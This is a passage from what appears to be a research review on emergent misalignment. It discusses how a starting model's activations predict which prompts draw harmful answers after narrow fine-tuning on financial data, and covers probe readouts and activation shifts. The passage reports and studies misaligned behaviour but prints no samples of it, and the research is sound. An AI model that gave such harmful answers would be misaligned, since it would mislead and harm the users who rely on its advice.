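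The regression predicts which questions will draw harmful answers, but much of its accuracy may come from the questions themselves. A request for financial advice leaves more room for a plausible harmful answer than a request to summarise a mathematics passage. Askin and colleagues had a language model label 240 prompts by how much room they left for a coherent misaligned answer, using only the text of the prompt. Prompts labelled as leaving more room tended to draw more misaligned answers after narrow fine-tuning. The activations of any model that represents the question's meaning could therefore contain some of the same information. Predicting the scores from an unrelated model's activations would show how much of the 20–50% is specific to the starting model.

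Zhang and colleagues also point out that the starting model can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning it on different narrow datasets led to different scores on the same questions. The training schedule seemed to matter less. They tried several learning-rate schedules on the financial data and found no run that was much better aligned at a similar or lower training loss.

A probe in the city experiment avoids the problem with questions because it compares models on the same task. Yang and Park ran unseen angle problems through each pretrained model before fine-tuning and fitted a linear readout of the correct angle at the point where the answer would begin. The readout's accuracy correlated at 0.64 with the model's later score on the mixed-region test when fine-tuning included the penalty on changing the map, but at only 0.32 after ordinary fine-tuning. Seven of the 27 models with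 the best readouts were among the 15 that generalised best, which is well above chance but leaves out more than half of those 15. Simple descriptions of the map's geometry did much worse, with correlations of at most 0.16, so the researchers still don't know which property makes a map good.

Zhang and colleagues also found that narrow fine-tuning shifted the activations of training prompts and evaluation prompts in similar directions. At the last token of the prompt, the shifts were more alike when the activations of the two kinds of prompt had overlapped more in the starting model. The inherited representation therefore seems to influence which prompts a narrow change affects. Some of this correlation is nearly automatic, however. If fine-tuning adds $\Delta W$ to a weight matrix, the output for an input activation $a$ shifts by $\Delta W a$, so two prompts with similar activations will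 shift in similar ways whether $\Delta W$ strengthens an old feature or writes along a new direction.
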